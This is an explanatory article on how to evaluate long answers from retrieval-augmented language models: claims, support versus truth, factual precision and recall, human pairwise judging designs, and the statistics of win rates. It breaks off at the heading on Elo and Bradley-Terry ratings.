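# Judging the correctness and comprehensiveness of long answers from retrieval-augmented language models

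## What do correctness and comprehensiveness mean for a long generated answer?

Retrieval-augmented generation supplies a language model with relevant documents to use when answering a question. When a user asks a question, a search component called the retriever picks the passages in a document collection that look most relevant. The language model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer. The collection may be Wikipedia, the open web or a company's internal files, and settings such as the length and number of passages vary between systems. In *RAG-QA Arena*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cut their documents into 100-word passages and gave each model the five that the retriever ranked highest.

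A name or a date is easy to mark, but a long-form answer is harder because it runs to a paragraph or more and makes several claims. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) asked a model who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, a question from *ASQA*, their collection of ambiguous questions with paragraph-long answers. The question names no year, and the collection lists three elections it could be about: 2017 and 2013, which Rick Kriseman won, and 2009, which Bill Foster won. The retriever had found the correct result for 2017, when Kriseman beat Rick Baker with 51.62 per cent of the vote. The model's answer included that result and the percentage, but it also wrongly listed Kriseman as the winner of an election in 2016, when the city held none, and Baker as the winner in 2017. It left out the 2013 and 2009 elections.

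A long answer that is only partly correct can't sensibly be marked "right" or "wrong". For *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) interviewed people who had compared pairs of long answers. They found comparing especially hard when part of an answer was correct and the rest contradicted or repeated itself.

Comparing a generated answer with a reference answer, one that people have written or approved, doesn't help much, because many questions have several good answers that look nothing alike. Stelmakh and colleagues measured how far two people's answers to the same question overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 49.6 for their own questions, whose writers worked from shared guidelines and source material, and 16.9 for ELI5, a set of open-ended questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". An evaluator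 who counted every difference from the reference as a mistake would fail most of the human answers too.

Evaluators usually judge correctness and comprehensiveness separately. Correctness is whether what the answer contains is true, and comprehensiveness is how much of what it should contain is there.

### True is one thing, supported is another

Correctness and comprehensiveness are both judged claim by claim, where a claim is a single statement that someone can check by itself. Some sentences have to be split into several claims. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) splits "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" into two, since one half could be true without the other. Other sentences need added context. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" was and at what moment.

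Correctness concerns whether an answer's claims are true, while support concerns whether a particular document backs them. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a simple test for support: a passage P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Their example is a short Wikipedia passage that gives George Harrison's dates of birth and death, his role as lead guitarist of the Beatles, and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968. The passage supports the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to calculate his age from the dates.

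Suppose an answer based on that passage adds that Harrison wrote "Here Comes the Sun". This is true, but the passage doesn't mention the song, so the claim is unsupported. A language model could easily produce it from what it learned in training.

A claim can also be supported but false if its source is wrong. Suppose a fan page misdates the album to November 1969, and the answer repeats the date. The claim passes the test for support because it is true that "according to this page, the album came out in November 1969." Rashkin and colleagues accept this consequence. They take the source as given and leave its trustworthiness to a separate evaluation.

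Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, found that raters judged answers to be supported much more often than they judged them to be true. Their system, GopherCite, attached a verbatim quotation from a web page to each answer. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into false answers. Raters who saw the quotations judged 59.3 per cent of the answers both plausible and supported. Raters who saw TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations judged 22.4 per cent of the same answers true.

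One question in the set was what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. That page was accurate, so even a reliable source can "support" a falsehood if the rater lets a figure of speech through. Menick and colleagues also point to a structural difficulty. If no web page bothers to deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, a system that must quote something has no quotation for the true answer. (One could object that the questions are freakish, and they are, deliberately. The size of the gap says little about everyday questions.)

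The word "hallucination" can refer to either side of this distinction, so figures for it are hard to compare. In the broad sense, it means generated content that is false or has no basis in the sources. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023), which proposes a scheme for judging search engines that write their answers, separates intrinsic hallucinations, where the model distorts information in its sources, from extrinsic ones, where it adds information that the sources lack. Baker's victory in 2017 is an intrinsic hallucination, while the remark about "Here Comes the Sun" would be an extrinsic one even though it is true.

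The same work observes that, outside narrow fields, checking whether a statement is true takes so much effort that evaluators often check only whether it is verifiable, meaning that someone can trace it to a reliable reference. Anyone reading a "correctness" score should therefore first find out whether evaluators checked the facts or only compared the answer with a document.

### What belongs in a good answer?

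An answer is comprehensive to the extent that it includes what a good answer should contain. Measuring this requires some idea of what that content is, but Dejl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to draw up a definitive list of facts for an open question. They instead choose a body of texts, assume that it contains all the key information, and measure what share of the relevant facts in those texts the answer includes.

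That makes the measure workable, but it also ties it to the choice of texts. If an evaluator builds the list from the passages that the system retrieved, any fact the retriever missed will not be on the list, and the answer will lose no credit for omitting it. In *CoverageBench*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) study retrieval by itself. They define information coverage as how much of the range of available relevant information the search results contain. Counting relevant documents is a poor substitute, because ten relevant documents may all contain the same fact.

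### Precision, recall and a worked example

Factual precision and factual recall turn the two ideas into fractions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the answer that are true}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{expected facts that the answer states}}{\text{all expected facts}}$$

F1, their harmonic mean, combines them into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

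F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An answer of one correct sentence, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10, would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18.

Many studies replace "true" in the first formula with "supported". *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) defines precision as the share of claims that a language model judges to be supported by retrieved evidence. On requests for short biographies, the best of the six models tested reached a precision of 14.1 per cent. Most claims were labelled "not supported" and the evidence contradicted a smaller share, so the score doesn't mean that the other 86 per cent were false. A low score can mean that the model invents things or that the evidence was thin, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

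Suppose a good answer to a question should state 8 facts. Answer A makes 5 claims, all true, that cover 4 of those facts. Answer B makes 12 claims, 9 of them true, and covers 7 of the facts.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 12 |
| True claims | 5 | 9 |
| Expected facts covered | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

(The true claims outnumber the facts covered because an answer can also say true things that nobody put on the list.)

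A is more correct, B is more comprehensive, and B has the higher F1. But F1 doesn't settle which is better, because that depends on how bad a false claim is compared with an omission. A has no false claims and 4 omissions, while B has 3 false claims and 1 omission. If each false claim carries a penalty of *e* and each omission a penalty of *o*, A's total is 4*o* and B's is 3*e* + *o*. B has the lower total only when *e* is less than *o*, and the two tie when the penalties are equal. A is therefore the better answer if a false claim is even slightly worse than an omission.

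F1 gives a different result because it is calculated from ratios, so B's 3 false claims count for less alongside its 9 true ones. If B included 12 more true claims, none of them on the list, its precision would rise from 0.75 to 0.875 even though it still contained every error.

There is a standard generalisation of F1 that makes the exchange rate explicit:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

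Setting β to 1 gives F1, and smaller values give precision more weight. At β = 0.5, answer A scores 0.83 and answer B 0.77, but B scores higher once β exceeds about 0.62. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight the evaluator gives precision relative to recall.

Whatever the value of β, the score still treats every fact on the list as equally important, which is rarely realistic. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and they weight recall by these ratings. Suppose that the 4 facts in answer A are the central ones and count three times as much as the other 4. A's recall then rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and its F1 to 0.86. This puts A ahead of B even under F1, because B's F1 is at most 0.83, whichever fact it leaves out.

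No formula can determine how much errors and omissions should count against an answer, because that depends on what the answer is for. Readers can look up missing information only if they know it is missing, and Dejl and colleagues argue that in sensitive fields omissions can do as much harm as false statements. For example, someone who asks which medicines to avoid while on a blood thinner could be harmed by taking a drug that the list left out.

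A pairwise judgement, in which a judge picks the better of two answers to one question, implicitly involves the same decision. A judge who picks B overall has decided how much its 3 errors matter, probably without noticing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, had experts in seven fields compare long answers in pairs. They recommended judging aspects such as factuality and completeness separately instead of giving a single overall score.

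### The same words for different things

Separate judgements only help if one knows what each of them asked, and here the literature is a mess.

"Correctness" is the term used least consistently. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses it in the everyday sense that the answer contains no factual errors. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls an answer correct if it is faithful to the article that the question is about, which is support. Stelmakh and colleagues call an answer correct to the extent that a reader could use it to answer each interpretation of an ambiguous question, which they acknowledge is recall.

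*Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* distinguishes factual correctness from "topical correctness", which a statement has if it falls within the scope of what the user wanted to know. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) adapted criteria from that scheme for crowdworkers and assessed topical correctness by asking which response "better answers the query". They left out factual correctness because judging it would have required comparing each response closely with its sources, which was reasonable for judgements that took about 0.6 minutes each. They therefore assessed a kind of "correctness" without asking whether the responses were true, although some crowdworkers may well have marked down answers they knew to be false.

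Han and colleagues count information as truthful only if it also helps answer the question, so accurate but unhelpful information doesn't count.

With comprehensiveness the names vary more (completeness, coverage, informativeness, recall), but the difference that matters is whether false content can earn credit.

| Work | Criterion | What counts towards it | Can false content count? |
|---|---|---|---|
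| Han and colleagues | Completeness | Truthful and helpful information | No |
| Stelmakh and colleagues | Completeness | All valid short answers to the question's different readings | No |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Completeness | Relevant information in the given article | Only if the article contains it |
| Dejl and colleagues | Comprehensiveness | Relevant facts in a chosen body of texts | Only if the texts contain it |
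| Jafari and colleagues | Factual recall | Facts extracted from retrieved evidence | Only if the evidence contains it |
| Xian and colleagues | Informativeness | Sufficient, relevant information without omissions or much redundancy | Yes, nothing in the definition excludes it |
| Gienapp and colleagues | Broad coverage, deep coverage | More aspects of the topic, more detail | Yes, nothing in the questions excludes it |

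Definitions that rely on sources give odd results when the sources disagree. Dejl and colleagues tested their measures on collections of texts that contradict one another. If two texts give different dates for the same event, an answer must include both dates to get full marks, even though at least one is wrong. This requirement is appropriate for a live controversy, and detecting one-sided answers was among their aims. But when one of the texts simply contains an error, an answer loses marks for leaving the error out.

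If a measure of comprehensiveness counts any content, true or false, an answer can score well even if it is entirely false. TruthfulQA, for example, counts an answer as informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. Of the GopherCite answers that raters checked against this criterion, 96.9 per cent were informative but only 22.4 per cent were true.

In the example of answers A and B, the comparison depends on how a judge treats B's three false claims. Suppose each concerns a different aspect of the topic that A doesn't cover. Under Han and colleagues' definition, these claims add nothing to B's completeness. Under the broad-coverage question that Gienapp and colleagues asked crowdworkers, they make B look better because it covers three more aspects. A finding that B is "more comprehensive but less correct" may then rest partly on counting the same three claims both for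 and against B.

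## How do human judges compare two answers?

What pairwise judgements can show depends largely on decisions that a study's organisers make before any judge starts reading.

### Setting up the comparison

Organisers first choose the questions, and poorly chosen ones produce votes that don't help separate the systems. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed three datasets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply. One dataset holds 24,000 votes on systems that search for information. Draws made up roughly 30 to 40 per cent of each dataset. They were about 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones, but the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. A study with many draws may therefore have used questions that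 were too easy to separate the systems.

The judging interface of *RAG-QA Arena* contains a pair of answers like "oral" and "Ubrogepant is administered orally" to the question of how patients take the drug ubrogepant. A judge may prefer the full sentence, but that choice doesn't show which source has more information.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) kept 40 questions from a popular set of 80, leaving out coding, mathematics, estimation puzzles, role-play and creative writing so that people without special knowledge could judge the answers. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how judges cope with technical material.

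If two systems differ in both their retriever and their language model, a win doesn't show which part was responsible. Han and colleagues gave every language model the same retrieved passages, so differences between the models' answers came from the models. They also compared each model's answer with the same human-written answer. For 11 models, this takes 11 comparisons per question, instead of 55 for every possible pair. This approach depends on a suitable opponent, because one that nearly always wins or nearly always loses makes the models hard to tell apart.

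Judges should not know who or what wrote each answer, because authorship labels can bias them and are easy to leave off. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people choosing between a human text and an AI rephrasing picked the AI version 51.2 per cent of the time when the texts had no labels and 68.4 per cent when it was labelled "Human Generated". *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a similar bias for literary passages, which persisted under the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". But *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of such labels on ratings of short fiction.

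Removing names may not hide an answer's source, because the text itself can reveal it. The human-written answers in *RAG-QA Arena* had a citation after each sentence, which Han and colleagues removed before the judging. In *ASQA*, the judges were the researchers who had built the systems. The model answers that Stelmakh and colleagues print are entirely in lower case, and one repeats whole sentences. Unless the judging screen corrected the text, the judges could probably often guess which answers came from a model.

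The order of the two answers should be random. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that judges preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. The paper mentions that people may favour whatever they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A properly random order would have ruled out the second explanation. Human judges' bias towards one position seems to be small. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated 10 per cent of its pairs with the answers swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time on average. But if one system always appears in the favoured position, even a small bias helps it on every question.

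The wording of each criterion determines whether judges can assess it separately from the others. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) includes instructions for a model judge, a language model that evaluates answers in place of a person. These instructions define completeness partly by whether the answer "accurately captures the main points". A judge who follows that definition has to mark an inaccurate answer down for both completeness and correctness for the same error. A question can just as easily be worded so that false claims earn credit for coverage.

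Organisers must also decide whether to allow ties. Wang and colleagues did not allow them because they wanted judges to look closely at small differences. This revealed preferences that were not visible in the scores. Judges consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But 22 per cent of all pairs still effectively ended in a tie, because the judges disagreed and their votes averaged out to roughly zero.

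When judges can declare a tie, they differ widely in how often they do so. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image quality, some judges never declared a tie and others did so in up to 25.7 per cent of comparisons. A single "tie" option also doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. When both answers in a *PARIKSHA* pair contained hallucinations, people still named a winner 53 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues added a "Neither response is valid" option.

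The material judges see alongside the answers limits what their votes can measure. Judges need the source passages to check whether an answer is supported, but the passages alone won't reveal that a source is wrong or that a fact is missing. *Demo: Guide-RAG*, a 2025 project on long COVID, gives its model judge the retrieved passages for faithfulness and for the overall verdict, but not for comprehensiveness. Without the passages or a list of expected facts, someone judging comprehensiveness can only compare the answers with each other and with what they already know, so they may never notice if both answers leave out the same important fact.

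Lastly, using more judges per pair can make the verdict more accurate. If each judge independently picks the better answer 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three will be right 78 per cent of the time. The gain disappears if the judges share a weakness, such as a liking for long answers, because they then agree on the wrong verdict.

On a fixed budget, more judges per pair usually means fewer questions. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations and found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible than spreading the budget over more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, which raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Those datasets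 concern safety and toxicity, where people disagree for their own reasons, so the figures don't carry over directly to factual answers, but they suggest that the usual three judges may be too few.

### ASQA: separate votes on 45 questions

Stelmakh and colleagues set an early pattern for judging long answers to ambiguous questions. Their judges compared answers in pairs and chose the better one separately for comprehensiveness, fluency and overall impression. A win earned one point and a tie half a point. Judges also checked each answer on its own against a list of the question's possible readings, and recorded the share of those readings a user could answer correctly using only that answer.

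The study used 45 randomly chosen questions, each with six answers. The researchers split the answers into three pairs and judged the pairs themselves, without knowing the source of each answer. One answer was the top passage from the retriever. Three came from versions of the T5 language model that received zero, one or five retrieved passages. People wrote the remaining two, one using the list of readings and the other after searching unaided.

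| Source of the answer | Readings answered (%) | Comprehensiveness | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top retrieved passage | 36.1 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| T5, no passages | 8.4 | 35.6 | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| T5, one passage | 25.7 | 36.7 | 38.9 | 41.1 |
| T5, five passages | 28.0 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| Person, unaided search | 52.7 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 74.4 |
| Person with list of readings | 94.3 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 88.9 |

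The five-passage model answered more than three times as many readings as the model without retrieval (28.0 per cent against 8.4), but their comprehensiveness scores were nearly equal, at 36.7 and 35.6. Each system took part in 45 comparisons, so these scores amount to 16.5 and 16 points, a difference of one tie.

With so few comparisons, a score near 36 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 20. Either model could therefore have a sizeable advantage despite the near-tie. Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that if one system truly wins 56 per cent of the votes that aren't ties, a study needs about 731 such votes to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. By the same formula, 45 votes are enough only when one system wins about 74 per cent of them. Lee warns that an inconclusive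 result often means that the study was too small, and doesn't show that the systems are equal.

Judges also rarely compared the two models' answers directly. If the pairing was random, they did so on about 9 of the 45 questions, and they compared each model's answer with a human-written one on about 18. Both models probably lost most of the comparisons with human-written answers, which would lower both scores and hide part of any difference between them.

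The difference in readings answered is better supported, because Stelmakh and colleagues also automatically searched the answers to all 948 questions in their development set for the exact wording of the expected short answers. The model without retrieval included 10.3 per cent of these short answers, and the five-passage model included 41.0 per cent.

The judges didn't find the five-passage model more comprehensive, but there may have been a difference too small to detect with 45 questions. The criterion may also have measured something other than whether an answer included the correct short answers. Stelmakh and colleagues define comprehensiveness as enough detail to understand why the question is ambiguous and how its short answers relate to each other. They use a separate term, completeness, for including all the short answers. An answer could therefore describe several elections in helpful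 detail and get every winner wrong. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, but its results make a very large gap in judged comprehensiveness unlikely.

The judges may have noticed the errors. The model without retrieval scored 21.1 for overall impression, far below its scores for comprehensiveness and fluency. No pairwise vote covered correctness, so the overall vote was the only one where false claims clearly should have counted. But the five-passage model led that vote by 7 points out of 45, and chance could produce a lead that size.

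### RAG-QA Arena: truth first, against a human answer

Han and colleagues ran a larger study, with 100 questions from each of seven fields, including finance, biomedicine and technology. Each main comparison was between an answer written by a person and one generated by a language model with five retrieved passages. For most fields, the human writers saw all the relevant documents with short answers highlighted, and had to combine every highlighted answer into one coherent text. Reviewers checked a tenth of each batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 90 per cent of the answers they checked were valid.

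The judges saw the question and the two answers in random order, without the passages. Han and colleagues left the passages out because they make the task longer and may themselves contain mistakes. The instructions set an order of priority:

1. If one answer is entirely truthful and the other isn't, prefer the truthful one.
2. If both contain something untruthful, prefer the one with less of it.
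3. If both are entirely truthful, prefer the one with more truthful or helpful information.
4. If they look equally good or are too hard to tell apart, choose "Not sure".

Judges had to treat information as untruthful if its truth was difficult for them to determine, and to treat conflicting statements the same way if the answer did not reconcile them. They could call an answer "better" or "slightly better", but Han and colleagues merged these grades when comparing the human judges with the model judge.

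Even careful judges could disagree under these rules. In one training example, the question is what historical cooks did with egg whites. The first answer explains a few uses clearly, while the second lists more uses in fragments that are partly unintelligible. The guidelines recommend slightly preferring the longer list but also accept "Not sure".

Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the results for three language models and the agreement between the human verdicts and those of a model judge given the same instructions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning the level expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

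| Language model | Human-written answer preferred (%) | Model's answer preferred (%) | Tie (%) | Correlation with model judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 11.0 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral | 54.4 | 31.7 | 13.9 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 | 65.0 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Excluding ties, people preferred the human-written answer to GPT-4's in 66 per cent of votes. Detecting a preference that strong takes about 98 votes by Lee's formula, and the study had more than 600, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

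The preference is less clear in meaning because the two sides had different information. The human writers worked from all the relevant documents, while GPT-4 had five passages of at most 100 words each. GPT-4 also had instructions to use only those passages and to reply "I couldn't find an answer" if they didn't help, which it did for 15.8 per cent of questions in the full test set. The human-written answers therefore probably won some comparisons in which GPT-4 gave no answer, and the result can't show that people write better answers than GPT-4 from the same evidence.

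The 11.0 per cent of ties is also a mixture of pairs that looked equally good, pairs that the judges found too hard to compare, and pairs on which the three judges reached no majority, which Han and colleagues counted as ties by default.

The model judge was itself a version of GPT-4, and its totals for the first row were similar to the human judges'. It preferred the human-written answer in 63.1 per cent of comparisons and GPT-4's in 32.0 per cent, with 4.9 per cent ties. But totals can match even when judges disagree about many individual pairs, and a kappa of 0.44 indicates only moderate agreement. Kappa rose to 0.71 when the human-written answer was compared with a bare list of extracts from the documents, an easy comparison in which human judges preferred the human-written answer 83.9 per cent of the time. Agreement therefore depends partly on how different the two answers are, as well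 as on how good the judges are.

### One vote, several votes or an order of priority

*ASQA* asked judges to vote on each criterion and on which answer was better overall. *RAG-QA Arena* asked for one vote, with the criteria in a fixed order of priority. Many other studies ask only which answer is better overall. These designs can give different results for the same pair of answers.

Take answers A and B from the earlier worked example: A is entirely true, while B covers more but contains three false claims.

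| Design | If the judge spots B's errors | If the judge misses them |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per criterion | A wins on correctness, B on comprehensiveness | Neither wins on correctness, B wins on comprehensiveness |
| Truth first, then helpfulness | A wins | B wins |
| One overall vote | Depends on the judge's own priorities | B probably wins |

Separate votes on each criterion preserve the most information, but they may not produce a winner until someone weighs the criteria against each other. They also don't show by how much an answer won. Judges have to make more decisions about each pair, as they did in the crowdsourcing study by Gienapp and colleagues.

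Asking judges separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgements. In *ASQA*, each system's scores for comprehensiveness and fluency are within 7 points of each other. Perhaps the better answers really were better in both respects, but judges who like an answer may also tend to favour it on every criterion.

Wu and Aji tested whether separate votes help. They had GPT-4 write correct and deliberately flawed answers of about 50 or 100 words, then edited them where necessary. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji used the judges' choices to calculate Elo ratings, a system from chess in which ratings rise with wins and fall with losses.

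When crowdworkers gave one overall vote, longer answers with several major errors earned a rating of 1025, while short correct answers earned 970. That 55-point gap means the longer answers would beat the short ones about 58 per cent of the time. Length therefore outweighed serious errors in the overall vote, and no one could tell this from the votes alone.

Wu and Aji then asked judges about accuracy alone. Crowdworkers barely distinguished short correct answers, which scored 963, from equally short answers with major errors, which scored 955. Experts separated the two much better. Under the overall vote, the gap had been larger, at 970 to 937. A vote on correctness is useful only if the judges can recognise errors, and rewording the question does not give them that ability.

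Ranking the criteria by priority always gives the organisers a definite rule for trading one against the other, which they can publish and defend, but it ignores how much the answers differ on each. Under Han and colleagues' rules, a single true sentence should beat a page of accurate information with one small mistake. Coverage counts only if both answers are entirely truthful, or seem so to the judge. Long answers are at a particular disadvantage because each additional claim may be one that the judge can't confirm.

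But if a judge overlooks B's three errors, the third rule favours B for containing more information, and the false claims help it win. The recorded vote doesn't show which rule decided it, so a win for the human-written answer could mean that the model's answer was false, that it contained too little information, or that the judge had doubts about it.

An overall vote is the quickest to collect and lets judges decide how much each quality of an answer matters. That suits a study of what people like, since readers make the same decision for themselves, but a vote alone doesn't record the judges' reasons. Wang and colleagues recovered some of those reasons by having judges write a justification for each preference.

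### Rating answers one at a time

The alternative to all three designs is pointwise rating, in which a judge scores each answer by itself, for example from 1 to 7. A score shows how good an answer is, whereas the winner of a pairwise vote may only be the better of two poor answers. But people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, judges scored images on a five-point scale. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. The judges ranked the images more alike when they compared them in pairs.

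Pairwise votes have their own weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) points out that judges are more likely to show bias towards an answer's position or length when they compare answers directly. The votes may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking fits them all.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same answers and converted the scores into wins and ties. The two methods agreed in only 40.6 per cent of 500 human comparisons, when chance alone would have produced about 33 per cent agreement given how often each method produced ties. They chose opposite winners in 14.2 per cent, and in about 45 per cent one gave a tie and the other a winner.

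Some of this was ordinary disagreement between people, since even two sets of pairwise votes agreed only 62.7 per cent of the time. But the judges who explained their choices sometimes valued different things. In one pair, judges who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while judges who scored each answer separately marked the denser one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions.

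The judging method even affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues improved a language model in two ways, using scores for one version and pairwise preferences for the other, and had people compare both versions with a reference model. When people judged answers in pairs, the preference-based version gained 11.2 percentage points over the original model and the score-based version gained 5.3. When people scored answers instead, the score-based version was slightly ahead, gaining about 5 points to the other's 4 or so.

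Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of judges' preferences and the difference between the responses' helpfulness scores. Their judges saw both responses together, scored each one for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, and only then chose between them. A judge who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to then prefer the second. This method collects both scores and preferences, but the preferences are not an independent check on the scores.

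## How are the votes turned into scores, and how reliable are they?

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, with each tie counting as half a win. Suppose judges compare a new system with an old one on 100 questions and vote on comprehensiveness. The new system wins 48 comparisons, ties 22 and loses 30, so its win rate is (48 + 11) / 100, or 59 per cent.

Another 100 questions would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool and measures the uncertainty with the standard error:

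$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i* (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and *s̄* is the average score. The standard error in the example is 4.3 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, in this case from 50.5 to 67.5 per cent. If someone repeated the study many times with new questions, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the win rate for the whole pool. This interval just excludes 50 per cent, so the lead is statistically significant, but it could be very small or large.

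A common shortcut for the standard error, the square root of *s̄*(1 − *s̄*)/*n*, is correct only when every score is 0 or 1. Miller points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used it for fractional scores, which tends to make intervals too wide. In the example, the shortcut gives an interval of 49.4 to 68.6 per cent, so the lead is no longer significant.

Both formulas rely on an approximation that improves with the number of questions, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred data points. The approximation fails most obviously at extreme win rates. For example, a system that wins all 20 of its comparisons gets a standard error of zero, even though it could still lose future ones.

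### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Suppose the same study also pays specialists to judge correctness, but can afford only 50 of the questions. The new system wins 12 comparisons, ties 29 and loses 9. Its win rate is 53 per cent, with an interval from about 44 to 62 per cent.

The interval includes 50 per cent, so the difference in correctness is not significant. The study shows that the new system is more comprehensive, but not that it is equally correct. A true win rate of 45 or 60 per cent would also fit these votes. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it.

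The study was also far too small. The new system won 12 of the 21 comparisons that weren't ties, or 57 per cent. By Lee's formula, a study needs about 515 votes that aren't ties to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a preference of that size. With ties as common as they are here, getting that many would take about 1,230 comparisons.

The study doesn't show that the new system does better on comprehensiveness than on correctness. The two win rates differ by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, assuming the rates are independent.

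Showing that two systems are practically equal requires a different test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends deciding on the smallest difference that would matter, and then testing whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If a win rate between 45 and 55 per cent counts as equal, the usual version of the test requires the 90 per cent confidence interval to lie within those bounds. In the example the interval runs from about 45 to 61, so the test does not show that the systems are equal. Even if they were exactly equal, the study would need about 450 comparisons to have a 90 per cent chance of showing that they are practically equal.

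Two systems can pass an equivalence test only because the judges can't recognise errors. Suppose the specialists don't know enough to check the answers and call 45 of the 50 comparisons a tie, with 3 wins and 2 losses for the new system. The win rate is 51 per cent and the 90 per cent interval runs from about 47 to 55, just inside the bounds, so the systems pass. The calculation counts a tie between two answers that nobody could check the same as a tie between two correct answers.

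### Several votes on the same question

Many studies have three or five people judge each pair. Counting each vote as a separate observation can make the interval too narrow. If three judges vote on each of the 100 questions and always agree, the extra 200 votes add no information about the systems. With the win rate still at 59 per cent, the correct interval remains 50.5 to 67.5, but the formula applied to all 300 votes gives 54 to 64.

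The usual remedy is a form of bootstrapping that resamples whole questions. A computer draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the votes on each question together and recalculates the win rate. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the win rates give the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method for repeated answers to one question and for questions that share a source passage.

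Standard errors can be much too small if they ignore how questions or votes are grouped. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. But Lee found that grouping votes by question made practically no difference on Chatbot Arena, because visitors ask their own questions, few of which recur. The correction therefore matters mostly for studies in which several judges assess answers to a fixed set of questions, as in most evaluations of long answers.

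Comparing systems on the same questions can also make a result more precise. Suppose judges compare each of two systems with the same human-written answers. Some questions will be hard for both systems, and subtracting one system's score from the other's on each question removes much of the effect of that shared difficulty. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of questions would. Miller recommends this method wherever possible. A direct vote between the two systems already has this advantage, because both answers are to the same question.

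### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

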